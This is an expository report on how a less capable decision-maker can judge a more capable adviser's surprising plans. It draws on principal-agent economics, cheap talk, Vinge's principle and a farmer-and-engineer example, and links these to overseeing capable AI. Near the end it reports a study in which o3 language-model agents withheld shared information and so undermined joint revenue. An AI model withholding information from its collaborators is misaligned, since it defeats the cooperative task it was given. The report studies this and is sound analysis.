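# Telling a Superior Plan from a Self-Serving One: How a Less Capable Agent Can Judge a More Capable Agent's Proposals

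## One surprising proposal, two explanations

People regularly have to accept or refuse plans that they cannot fully judge. A patient consents to an operation, or a town council votes on a flood barrier that only its engineers understand. In this report, the adviser is the more capable party, who knows more or reasons better and proposes the plan, and the decision-maker is the less capable party, who accepts or refuses it. Economists study such relations as the principal-agent problem, which is how to get a delegate to act in the interest of the person who delegates. Philosophers ask when a layperson may believe an expert, and some artificial intelligence researchers ask how anyone could rely on a machine that plans better than its makers.

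A stream crosses a farmer's land and floods her lower field most springs. She knows no hydraulics, and on her own she would dig the bed deeper. The water engineer she consults wants instead to divert the stream at the top of the farm, lead it in a long loop across her upper meadow, close to a neighbour's mill, and return it to the old bed just above the field that floods. This looks perverse to her, because it puts more water on her land and the water still ends up where it did the damage.

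The engineer's proposal has two possible explanations. The first is that the plan is better than anything the farmer would have found. A longer course is less steep, so the water would slow down, spread over a meadow that can bear it, and reach the lower field over several days instead of in one night. The second is that the engineer owns a share in the mill, the loop will fill the millpond, and the farmer would be giving up a meadow for the engineer's benefit. The engineer would offer the same drawing and the same assurances in either case.

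A superior plan is one that is better by the decision-maker's own goals than any plan she could find alone. A shared-goal adviser wants what she wants, while self-serving advisers pursue other goals at her expense when doing so benefits them. The recognition problem is her inability to tell from the proposal whether it is a superior plan or a self-serving one. It arises because the adviser is more capable than she is. If the farmer could do the hydraulics, she would work out what the loop does to her field, and the engineer's interest in the mill would not affect her judgment of the plan.

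### Competence and goals

The farmer does not know how skilled the engineer is with water or what he wants. These are separate unknowns, though the question "can I trust him?" covers both. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), measure each separately in a model of people who hand decisions to machines. They measure an agent's capability by where the result of its choice falls between the worst and best results it could get for itself, given what everyone else does. The result's value to anyone else does not affect the score. To measure alignment, they put the person's and the agent's preferences on a common scale and use the distance between them to give a score from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. They require that any level of capability be possible with any level of alignment. For example, a self-driving car fails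 in alignment if it takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the coast road, and in capability if it tries to find the quickest road but miscalculates.

So engineers can be skilled or incompetent whether they mean well or have their own interest in the mill. Skill helps the farmer only if the engineer's goals are right. If they are wrong, a skilled engineer may well do her more harm than an incompetent one.

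The question about competence is the older one. In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how a novice can choose between two rival experts, Goldman traces it to a passage in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias has proposed that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. It seems that a person who had it could tell real experts from pretenders in every field. Socrates denies this. He argues that we know health by medicine and building by the builder's art, so a general science of knowledge would reveal at most that a man knows something, not what he knows. To find out whether he is a doctor, one must look at cases of health and disease and ask whether what he says about them is true and what he does about them is right. Nobody can judge either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack,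 since one will only recognise "one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

This account of how people detect incompetence is too pessimistic. Goldman imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut while a stranger describes the make and colour of passing cars. When the man opens his eyes, he sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. He doesn't need to know anything about cars to stop believing the stranger. Similarly, the farmer can check whether the engineer ever visited the meadow, or go to another farm to see whether the ditches the engineer dug there still hold.

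The man could also pass Socrates' test and still mislead the farmer. If her cousin, a hydraulic engineer, certified that the man knows his trade, she would still have to wonder about the mill. Medical knowledge makes a doctor equally good at curing people and poisoning them, so a fellow doctor who confirms that knowledge has not shown how it will be used. Goldman's definition of an expert has the same limit, though it suits his purposes. It requires a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the ability to reach true answers to new questions there, but it does not require the expert to pass those answers on.

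The farmer also can't judge the plan from the engineer's goals alone, because a self-serving adviser sometimes gains nothing by acting at her expense. He may own half the mill and the loop may still save the field, because the course that fills the millpond is also the one that slows the flood. Discovering his share in the mill should make her more careful, but she still won't know from it how the water will behave.

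### Three ways of being less capable

The farmer may have less information than the engineer, reason less well, or know less about what can be done at all. Which judgements she can't make depends on which of these gaps she has.

The engineer has information that the farmer lacks. He has surveyed the meadow's levels, dug test pits, and obtained records of twenty years of spring floods. She might work out for herself that the loop makes sense if she had those facts, but without them she cannot judge whether the plan's premises are true. Most economic models of delegation concern only this condition. In them, the adviser observes the state of the world, the decision-maker knows only how probable each state is, and both know the same list of possible actions. The engineer can tell the farmer what he knows, so the condition would disappear if she could believe him.

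Two people with the same information can still differ in reasoning power, as when one chess player sees far more than another in the same position. Even with the whole survey, the farmer cannot work out where the water will stand in March. She can accept every premise and still be unable to judge whether the conclusion follows. Standard decision theory has trouble describing her because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows. Such a reasoner would know exactly what the engineer will do just from knowing that he will act rationally, whereas the farmer can be quite sure that he is competent and have no idea what he will draw.

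Finally, Schipper (2014), in a handbook chapter, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Suppose the farmer has never heard of groundwater. She has never considered whether there is any under the meadow, so she does not even think it improbable. Schipper elsewhere defines unawareness by behaviour. A person who is unaware of an event ignores both the event and its opposite in her choices, whereas a person who is certain the event will not happen ignores only the event and would bet on its opposite. The unaware farmer cannot judge whether the plan is the best one available, because she cannot list the alternatives. Even if she checks the loop perfectly, she may never learn that a cheap pond would have done the same job.

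An adviser can exploit this without lying. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models a decision-maker who draws up a list of permitted actions and lets her adviser choose from it once he has learned the state of the world. The actions lie on a scale, and in every state he prefers a somewhat higher one than she does. If she knew of all the actions, she would set a cap. But she can permit only actions she knows about, and before she draws up the list he can tell her of more or keep quiet. Under conditions the paper specifies, he does better by concealing the actions around the point where her cap would have been. She must then either stop well short of that point or permit something beyond it, and she goes beyond it because she wants the benefit of his knowledge. In the paper's application, a procurement manager shows head office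 real products with fairly extreme features, which it fully understands, and hides the moderate ones.

In a companion paper, Auster and Pavoni used reports from about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that the less knowledgeable ones had received shorter menus, with products they saw as more extreme. The model predicts this pattern, though self-reports cannot show that any bank hid products on purpose. The model also covers the case where the adviser may propose new options after learning the state. The unaware decision-maker then cannot compare his proposal with those he would have made in other states, because she cannot think of them. She therefore reads less into it than a fully aware person would and accepts many of his proposals, which benefits both of them.

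This would trouble the farmer only if she thought her own list of options might be incomplete. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) presents a formal model in which a person can know that someone else may be aware of something she is not. The farmer is in that position when she unrolls the drawing. She knows that the engineer may have left something out, but she cannot say what.

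### Predicting a plan and judging it

A superior plan is by definition one that the decision-maker could not have found. She may still be able to judge it, although an argument named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge can seem to prove that she can't. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work with much material on artificial intelligence, reprints a passage in which he recalls the editor's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The argument is that an author would have to be as clever as a much cleverer character to know how that character would think.

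The general version is Vinge's principle. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* proves this using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it does. But you are assumed to play worse, so you cannot predict its moves. The principle doesn't apply to simple games like noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play and a superior player's moves would not be surprising.

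A reader's comment on the same page objects that one could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict every move. This is true for someone with unlimited time, as the commenter half suspects, but the principle concerns what an agent can work out with the time and computing power it has. The pencil-and-paper method also requires a written copy of the program, and nobody has one for the engineer.

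The argument rules out the weaker player producing the move before seeing it, but it has no bearing on what that player can do once the move is on the board. Even if the farmer could recognise a superior plan on sight, she would not have time to find one without the engineer's help by going through every possible plan, because there are far too many ways to dig up a farm. Judging a plan can be easy even when finding it is hopeless. Someone who has stared at a chess problem for an hour without success can follow the forced mate in a minute once a friend plays it out.

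A good strategy is not always easy to recognise. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* distinguishes an agent whose strategies we cannot foresee from one whose strategies we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the website LessWrong, illustrates the second case with a person of the tenth century who wants to cool a house. He understands the problem and can suggest sensible solutions, such as running water from the stream through the living room. But if he were shown the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would not expect it to work, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that he does not know. This is a stronger claim than Vinge's principle and needs its own support. The evidence for it includes the repeated mistakes of past centuries about what was possible, and the messiness of domains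 like human psychology. The evidence against it comes from domains that people know very well. We can be confident, for example, that no chemist, however brilliant, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. It is not obvious where a farm lies between these extremes. The tenth-century householder would be convinced if someone explained the missing physics or switched the machine on, but the farmer would have to rely on the engineer for the explanation and dig up the meadow to try the plan.

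Vinge's principle also lets the farmer forecast how things will end. A spectator who cannot say where Deep Blue will move can still say with some confidence that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible next moves. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought very unlikely, you are pleased, because you had good reason to think the move poor, but if Deep Blue plays one, you should be worried. Deep Blue plays the move it considers most likely to win, so it must have rated this one above the move you thought best, and its search most likely found something you missed.

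An odd plan from an able engineer is therefore a better sign than an odd plan from an incompetent one. Oddness alone does not show ability. As Arbital notes, a system can surprise people by searching where they do not look and still be less capable than they are. But even if the engineer is able, the farmer may conclude only that the loop serves his goals unusually well. She does not know whether he is her partner or her opponent, so she cannot tell whether that is good for her.

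### What an odd plan does to trust

Trust is the decision-maker's probability that she is facing a shared-goal adviser. Suppose the farmer's trust is 0.6 before the engineer shows her his drawing. Bayes' rule, which is the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, determines what her trust should be afterwards. The answer depends on how often each kind of adviser would propose a plan that looks like this one.

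Suppose first that a self-serving engineer can make his plan look just like a superior one. Then both kinds of engineer produce such drawings equally often, so seeing one gives her no evidence either way. Her trust stays at 0.6, however bizarre the drawing is.

Suppose instead that 90% of self-serving engineers would propose something odd, and 50% of shared-goal ones. Picture a hundred engineers. Sixty share the farmer's goals, and thirty of those bring odd plans. Forty are self-serving, and thirty-six of those do. Of the sixty-six odd plans, thirty come from engineers on her side:

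trust after an odd plan = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45

If he had proposed an ordinary ditch, her trust would have risen to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 0.88, by the same calculation. Other frequencies can reverse the effect. If self-serving engineers tried to look conventional and only 20% of them proposed odd plans, an odd plan would raise her trust to about 0.79.

The farmer's trust in the engineer differs from the probability that the plan is good for her, because well-meaning engineers make mistakes and self-serving ones sometimes propose plans that benefit both parties. Suppose odd plans turn out well for the farmer nine times in ten when the engineer shares her goal, and three times in ten when the engineer is self-serving. With trust at 0.45, the loop then has a chance of about 0.57 of doing her good. Whether she should dig it depends on what she stands to gain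 and lose. Those stakes determine her acceptance threshold, the lowest level of trust at which accepting is better than refusing.

The weak spot in this calculation is the 90%, because the engineer's habits are not fixed. He chooses his drawing and can guess how the farmer will react to it. Game theory studies choices that depend on one another in this way, and we will need three of its terms. A player's *type* is the hidden fact about him that determines what he wants or what he can do. The engineer's type is either shared-goal or self-serving, and only he knows which.

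An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing his own while the others keep theirs. When there are types, the beliefs must fit too, so the farmer's trust after seeing a drawing must follow by Bayes' rule from what each type does. If farmers start turning away everyone who brings an odd plan, a self-serving engineer who could get what he wants with a plain-looking ditch will bring one instead, and the 90% figure will fall sharply. The figure can hold in equilibrium only if he has a reason to keep bringing the odd plan despite the suspicion, for instance because no plain ditch will fill the millpond. How much the farmer can learn from a plan's oddness therefore depends on how badly the self-serving engineer needs an odd plan.

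An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 2, but both players would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

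In a *repeated game*, the same players play more than once, so each can base their choices on what the other did before. Over four rounds of this dilemma, each player gets 8 if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. If the farmer has one stream to mend and will never see the engineer again, they play only once. If the farmer needs a ditch dug every year, the game repeats, and the engineer has next year's fee to consider when he draws up this year's plan.

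## Why rational doubt turns down good plans

### The acceptance threshold

The farmer can accept the loop or refuse it. If she refuses, her farm stays as it is, and we can count that outcome as 0. Suppose that a shared-goal engineer's loop is a superior plan, from which she gains G, and that a self-serving engineer's loop costs her L. With t for her trust, accepting is worth on average

t × G − (1 − t) × L

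She should accept only if this is more than 0, which means only if

t > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is her acceptance threshold.

Let G be 10 and L be 20, and suppose that both kinds of engineer bring odd drawings equally often, so that her trust is still 0.6. The threshold is 20/30, or 2/3. Accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she should send the engineer away, even though he is probably on her side and his plan is probably good.

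Suppose there are a hundred farmers in her position, each with her own engineer. If they all accept, sixty gain 10 each, for a total of 600, and forty lose 20 each, for a total of 800. If they all refuse, they avoid the loss of 800 but give up the gain of 600. Refusal therefore forgoes an expected gain of 6 per farmer, all of it from shared-goal advisers. The sixty who turned down a good plan made no mistake in their reasoning, because nothing they knew distinguished them from the other forty. A farmer should pay at most 6 to learn for certain which kind of engineer she has, because she could then accept good plans and refuse bad ones, and would gain 6 more on average than if she refused every plan.

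The threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. It is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain. With trust at 0.6 and a possible loss of 20, the farmer should accept once the possible gain exceeds about 13.3. The engineer cannot persuade her by promising a larger gain, because a self-serving engineer would make the same promise, so the farmer has to rely on her own estimate of what a superior plan could do for her.

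A more able engineer does not necessarily make accepting the plan more attractive either. If he could do twice as much good and twice as much harm, the threshold would stay at 2/3, but accepting would be worth −4 instead of −2. The good he can do also stops once the field is dry, while he could still ruin the rest of the farm. Beyond that point, more ability raises only L, which raises the threshold.

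The formula is based on the assumption that shared-goal engineers always bring good plans and self-serving ones always bring harmful ones. Suppose instead that plans succeed at the earlier rates of nine in ten for shared-goal engineers and three in ten for self-serving ones. At trust 0.6, the loop then has a 0.66 chance of turning out well, and accepting is worth 6.6 − 6.8 = −0.2. The trust she needs falls from 0.67 to about 0.61, so she still narrowly refuses.

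### Why good advisers leave first

The farmer's trust depends on which engineers are looking for work, and the engineers can go elsewhere. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly this can harm a market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in a background paper for the Nobel prize he shared, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

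Akerlof's example is the used car market. After some months, an owner knows whether his car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one). A buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price reflects the quality of the average car, so the owner of a good one is offered too little and keeps it. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

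Akerlof gives an example in which the better cars keep leaving the market until no cars are sold. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 1/2, which is worth only 3/4 to a buyer. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars then refuse to sell. At a price of 0.4, the average car on offer is worth 0.3 to a buyer. At any price where only some owners will sell, a buyer gets on average three quarters of what he pays, and at higher prices he does no better, so nobody buys. If buyers and sellers knew equally much about the cars, trade would create an average of half a unit of value per car. Akerlof therefore argues that the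 cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money buyers lose to cheats.

Good advisers often have other uses for their time. Suppose a district has a hundred water engineers. Seventy-five share the farmers' goals, twenty-five are self-serving, and no farmer can tell them apart. With a gain of 10 from a good plan and a loss of 20 from a bad one, a plan is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 to a farmer on average, so she will pay a fee of at most 2.5. Twenty-five of the shared-goal engineers can earn 3 building roads, and they leave. Fifty of the remaining seventy-five engineers share the farmers' goals, so trust is now exactly 2/3 and a plan is worth nothing on average. The farmers stop paying, and the other fifty shared-goal engineers leave too because they need to earn a living. The self-serving engineers stay because the mill pays them. Every farmer chose correctly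 at every step, but the district lost seventy-five engineers who could each have brought a gain of 10, including twenty-five whose time was worth only 3 elsewhere.

Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. In that market, the seller knows less than the buyer. When the insurer raises the premium to cover its risks, the healthiest customers drop out and the remaining ones cost more to insure. He cites a 1956 national survey in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and only 31% of those over 65. The drop fits his account but doesn't prove it, because the most common kind of insurance was group insurance, which generally went with a job, so retirement would also have reduced the figure.

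The market does not have to collapse. Good advisers stay as long as the doubtful farmer will pay them more than their alternatives would. If a car in Akerlof's example were worth more than twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, the average car for sale would be worth more than its price, and all of them could sell. The district would also have kept its engineers if none of the seventy-five could have earned more than 2.5 elsewhere.

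### Approving a plan without understanding it

Doubt does not always lead to refusal. Boards approve investments they could not have worked out themselves, and thesis supervisors let students pursue questions the students know more about. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A superior can hold formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority.

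In their model a principal hires an agent to find a project. At least three candidates look identical beforehand, and for each party at least one is so bad that neither would pick blindly. Both can investigate, and more effort raises the chance of learning what every project is worth, but an investigation that fails reveals nothing. If the agent succeeds, he recommends the project he likes best. If the principal has succeeded too, she ignores him and takes her own favourite, which gives her a profit of B. If she has learned nothing, she approves his recommendation, which gives her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how congruent their interests are.

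The simplest version of the model has only two projects worth considering. One of them gives the principal B, one of them gives the agent a private benefit, and the alternative gives each of them nothing. The probability that the same project is best for both is α, which plays the same role as the farmer's trust. An uninformed principal approves whenever α is above 0, because even a useless project leaves her no worse off than having none. Her possible loss L is 0, so the acceptance threshold is also 0. With B at 10 and α at 0.6, approving is worth 6 to her. For the farmer, who has the same trust and the same possible gain, accepting is worth −2 because she could also lose 20.

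Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this condition in a footnote. They add a third project that would lose the principal money and suppose that the agent can prove facts about the projects. An uninformed principal would then approve the agent's choice only after he proves it is not the harmful one. How congruent their interests must be for her to approve without proof depends on how much damage a bad project could do.

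In this model, doubt hurts even a principal who approves everything she cannot judge. The less the agent's interests match hers, the more she investigates, and so the more often she overrules him. He then has less to gain from finding a good project and puts less work into looking. An engineer who expects the farmer to replace his plan with her own will not spend a week digging test pits. The agent also withholds facts that would make the principal's investigation easier when he is likely to find a project himself and expects little benefit from the one she would choose.

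### What doubt does to honest advice

An adviser who expects doubt can also change what he recommends. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which of his plans is better. Their interests differ only because he gets nothing if she rejects them all. This is a much milder conflict of interest than a share in a mill, and most consultants have it, including those who care about their clients.

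Their numerical example can be applied to the farm. Suppose the engineer has two plans, a loop worth either 7 or 1 and a holding pond worth either 6 or 4. Each plan's two values are equally likely, and only he knows the true ones. The farmer can also dig her own ditch, whose value they both know. Before he speaks, the pond looks better to her because it is worth 5 on average and the loop is worth 4. But if he always recommends the better of his two plans, he recommends the loop only when it is worth 7 and the pond only when the loop is worth 1. The pond is still worth 5 on average when he recommends it, so the loop is the more attractive plan once recommended.

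If her ditch is worth less than 5, she accepts whatever he recommends and he has no reason to mislead her. If it is worth 5.2 and she believed he was honest, she would accept a loop and refuse a pond. An engineer who knew the loop was worth 1 would still recommend it, because he would rather she adopt a poor plan of his than none. She can foresee this, so complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium.

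In the equilibrium that replaces it, he still recommends the loop when it is worth 7, and the pond when it is worth 6 and the loop 1. When the pond is worth 4 and the loop 1, he panders by recommending the loop a third of the time. Because he recommends the weaker pond less often, the ponds he does recommend are now worth 5.2 on average, the same as her ditch. She is therefore willing to accept some of them, and she accepts one in four, along with every loop he recommends. When his pond is worth 4 and his loop 1, he does equally well by recommending either, because a quarter of 4 is 1.

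The farmer now averages 5.75, down from 6 when her ditch was worth only 5. The better ditch has left her worse off because she is harder to persuade and the engineer has adapted his advice. Once the ditch is worth more than 5.5, she accepts nothing he recommends, and both of them lose the loops worth 7.

She would do better to let him decide, because he would choose the better plan every time and she would average 6 again. Che and colleagues show that handing over the decision beats taking advice whenever the advice involves pandering. This depends on the two of them ranking the plans the same way, and the farmer who suspects the adviser has a share in the mill does not know whether they do.

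In this example the engineer panders towards the riskier plan. Often, though, the plan that looks better after a recommendation also looked better from the start, and then the engineer recommends the unusual plan too rarely. An engineer who knows that the farmer expects little of loops may recommend a ditch even when a loop would serve the farmer better. The farmer's doubt then keeps the engineer from proposing the better plan at all.

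Prendergast's 1993 theory of yes-men describes a different reason for telling people what they expect to hear. As Che and colleagues summarise it, a worker whose supervisor evaluates him subjectively tries to guess what she privately knows. If the farmer judges the engineer by how well his findings match what she has seen of the stream, he has a reason to ask her neighbours where she thinks the water comes from, and to report that it comes from there. He can do this without caring which plan she chooses. If she does not realise what he has done, she will take his report as an expert's confirmation of her own opinion.

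Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested how people behave in such situations. In 2011 they ran four sessions at Indiana University, each with ten business students playing consultants and ten playing clients. One of two projects, A or B, was good for the client and the other was worthless to the client. The consultant knew which was good and could only recommend A or recommend B. The client could follow the advice or take an alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10, which only the client knew. A consultant whose client took the alternative earned nothing.

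Each session went through four treatments of ten rounds, and within a treatment every client met every consultant once, anonymously. In the first treatment, a consultant earned $8 whichever project the client chose, and the good project was worth $10 to the client. In the second, the consultant earned $10 for A and $5 for B, and the client knew this. In the third, each consultant was equally likely to have the equal or the unequal pay, and the client did not know which. In the fourth, pay was equal again, but B was worth only $5 to the client even when it was the good project. The percentages below come from the last five rounds of each treatment.

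| Treatment | Recommended A when B was good | Recommended B when A was good | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher pay for A, known | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Pay unknown: consultants paid more for A | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Pay unknown: consultants with equal pay | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal pay, A worth more to client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

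When clients knew that A paid the consultant more, they became more suspicious than the consultants deserved. Given how often consultants lied, a client who cared only about average earnings would have accepted a recommendation of A 68% of the time, but the clients accepted it 45% of the time. Dislike of risk may explain part of the gap. In the fourth treatment, consultants who earned the same either way usually recommended the project that clients already favoured, even when it was worthless, as the theory of pandering predicts.

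The third treatment shows most directly how doubt affects unbiased consultants. When clients knew that pay was equal, consultants wrongly recommended B in only 10% of the cases where A was good. When clients could not tell whether a consultant was biased, unbiased consultants did so in 51% of those cases. They avoided recommending A because it now looked like what a biased consultant would recommend. Advisers who fear for their reputation in later dealings feel a similar pressure, but here the loss of the immediate sale was enough. Clients did not seem to notice this change in the advice. They accepted 72% of recommendations for B, when accepting 66% would have been best, though a difference this small could be chance.

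Both sides earned less because of this. Clients made about $27 on average in the rounds that Chung and Harbaugh analysed, compared with the $20 they would have made by ignoring all advice. If the consultants had always told the truth and the clients had acted on it, clients would have averaged $37.50, and consultants would have averaged $29.25 instead of $22.02.

The experiment has only four observations, because students in a session influence one another and Chung and Harbaugh therefore count each session as one. The predicted differences in lying appeared in all four sessions, but with so few, their main statistical test cannot give a probability below 1 in 16 that such a pattern arose by chance. All sessions also went through the treatments in the same order, so some consultants may have lied more later on simply because they had learned that it paid.

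### Unequal players in a game both can read

*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) provides evidence that people of unequal ability can cooperate. In the study, 214 people in Heidelberg took a standard reasoning test, completing 36 visual patterns of increasing difficulty, and returned two days later to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing again, and when a game ended everyone got a new partner at random.

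In half of the sessions, the players all came from either the upper half or the lower half of the test scores. The other sessions mixed the two. Nobody told the players how the groups were formed, and only one of them guessed that it had to do with intelligence. During the first twenty games, players in the low-scoring sessions cooperated about 22 percentage points less than those in the mixed sessions, and players in the high-scoring sessions about 10 points more. After that, the high-scoring sessions no longer differed reliably from the mixed ones, while players in the low-scoring sessions still cooperated less. Overall, mixed groups cooperated more and earned more than separated ones.

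The less able players gained from the mixing. Test scores did not predict whether someone would cooperate in the first round, so the difference between the groups came from what they learned during play. People became more likely to open with cooperation when their earlier partners had done so, and the less able players met more such partners in mixed groups. The more able players earned somewhat less than they would have among themselves, and after a partner defected, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round than similar players in the high-scoring sessions.

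Proto and colleagues attribute this harshness to mistakes. Following a strategy means remembering what it requires and keeping track of what the other player did, and their model assumes that less able players make more mistakes. As mistakes become more common in a group, strategies that forgive them do worse, and players move towards harsher ones. Their estimates from the experiment fit this account. So the difference in ability makes cooperation harder, but these players overcame much of the difficulty by playing repeatedly.

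They could do so because they easily understood one another's moves. Each player had two options, knew what each combination paid, and saw the partner's choice after every round. A clever player had no superior form of cooperation that others would mistake for defection, and he could not defect without his partner finding out at once. When the farmer looks at the engineer's drawing, she can rule out neither possibility. The players' measured intelligence also differed by at most about fifty points, and usually by much less, so the experiment cannot show whether cooperation would survive a far larger gap.

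Greater ability does not make an agent more willing to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten identical language-model agents to maximise their joint revenue by sharing information, at no cost to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Capability did not predict performance across the eight models tested. When software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, which suggests that its agents could do the task and had failed mainly because they withheld information from one another.

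## What an adviser's word can convey

If the farmer asked the engineer whether he was on her side, he would say yes, and so would an engineer who owned half the mill. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning messages that anyone can send freely and that the listener cannot verify. Cheap talk can still have value, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk*. People act on what they hear, and a listener who acts on a lie may make a mistake that hurts the liar too.

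Their example is a company with a demanding job and an easy one, where only the applicant, Sally, knows how able she is. Suppose the easy job would bore her if she is able, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if she is not. She then has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able, and the company learns nothing. A claim is credible when the speaker would not want the listener to believe it if it were false.

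The claim "I am on your side" fails this test because both kinds of engineer want the farmer to believe it. But she also needs to know about the stream, and on that subject even a self-serving engineer may want roughly what she wants. How much he can tell her depends on how far apart their wishes are.

### Why exact answers fail

Suppose the farmer has settled on the loop and only has to decide how deep to dig it. If it is too shallow, her field will flood, and if it is too deep, it will drain her meadow. The best depth for her is between 0 and 1 metre. The engineer knows the exact figure, but she considers every depth in that range equally likely. He wants the channel b metres deeper than is best for her, where b is fixed, because more water would then reach the mill. We call b his bias and assume for now that she knows it. He sends her a message, and she then digs to the depth that seems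 best to her. Each person's loss is the square of the distance, in metres, between the actual depth and the depth they wanted, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad.

This is the standard special case of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Let b be 1/20, or 5 centimetres. If the farmer believed every number the engineer gave her, he would say 45 centimetres when the best depth was 40, and get the depth he wanted. If she allowed for this and dug 5 centimetres less than he said, he would say 50. He can offset any fixed amount she subtracts, so complete honesty is not an equilibrium, even though they disagree by only 5 centimetres.

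Farrell and Rabin explain that this argument assumes his words must have a precise meaning, so it doesn't show that he can tell her nothing. Suppose her digger could cut only at multiples of 20 centimetres, and the best depth was always one of these. If the engineer were honest, he would get a channel 5 centimetres shallower than he wanted. If he exaggerated by one step, it would be 15 centimetres too deep for him, so he would tell the truth. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which the steps are too small to keep the adviser honest. They are 1/4 apart and his bias is 3/16, so he misses his preferred outcome by 3/16 if he is honest, but by only 1/16 if he exaggerates by one step. For any given bias, an adviser will stop being honest once the steps are small enough.

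A channel can have any depth, so depth doesn't naturally come in such steps. Crawford and Sobel showed that the players can create them by using vague words.

### Three words for depth

If two messages would lead the farmer to dig different depths, the engineer prefers the shallower one when the best depth is low and the deeper one when it is high, and he switches at a single point. Each message therefore covers an unbroken range of best depths. At the switching point, he wants a depth halfway between the two, and she wants 5 centimetres less than that. The shallower depth is her best response to a range that goes no higher than this point, so it cannot be deeper than the depth she wants there. The halfway depth is therefore at least 5 centimetres deeper than the shallower one. This means the two depths are at least 10 centimetres apart, so only a limited number of them fit between 0 and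 1 metre.

Wolitzky's lecture proves that every equilibrium of the model has this form. The theorem that such equilibria exist is also correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

To find the categories, note that the farmer digs to the middle of whichever range the engineer names. He must be indifferent between two neighbouring messages at the boundary between them, since otherwise he would misreport depths close to it. A little algebra shows that each category must then be wider than the one below it by 4b, which here is 20 centimetres. If there are three categories and the lowest has width w, then

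w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1

so w is 2/15, and the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. Four categories are impossible, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2 metres.

| Best depth for the farmer | What the engineer says | Depth she digs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 cm | "shallow" | 6.7 cm |
| 13.3 to 46.7 cm | "medium" | 30 cm |
| 46.7 to 100 cm | "deep" | 73.3 cm |

At the upper cut-off, for example, the engineer would like 51.7 centimetres but can get only 30 or 73.3, each 21.7 away. He would exaggerate by 5 centimetres if he could, but the only exaggeration available is too large. The categories widen towards the top because he is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so his most precise message is the one that suits the mill least.

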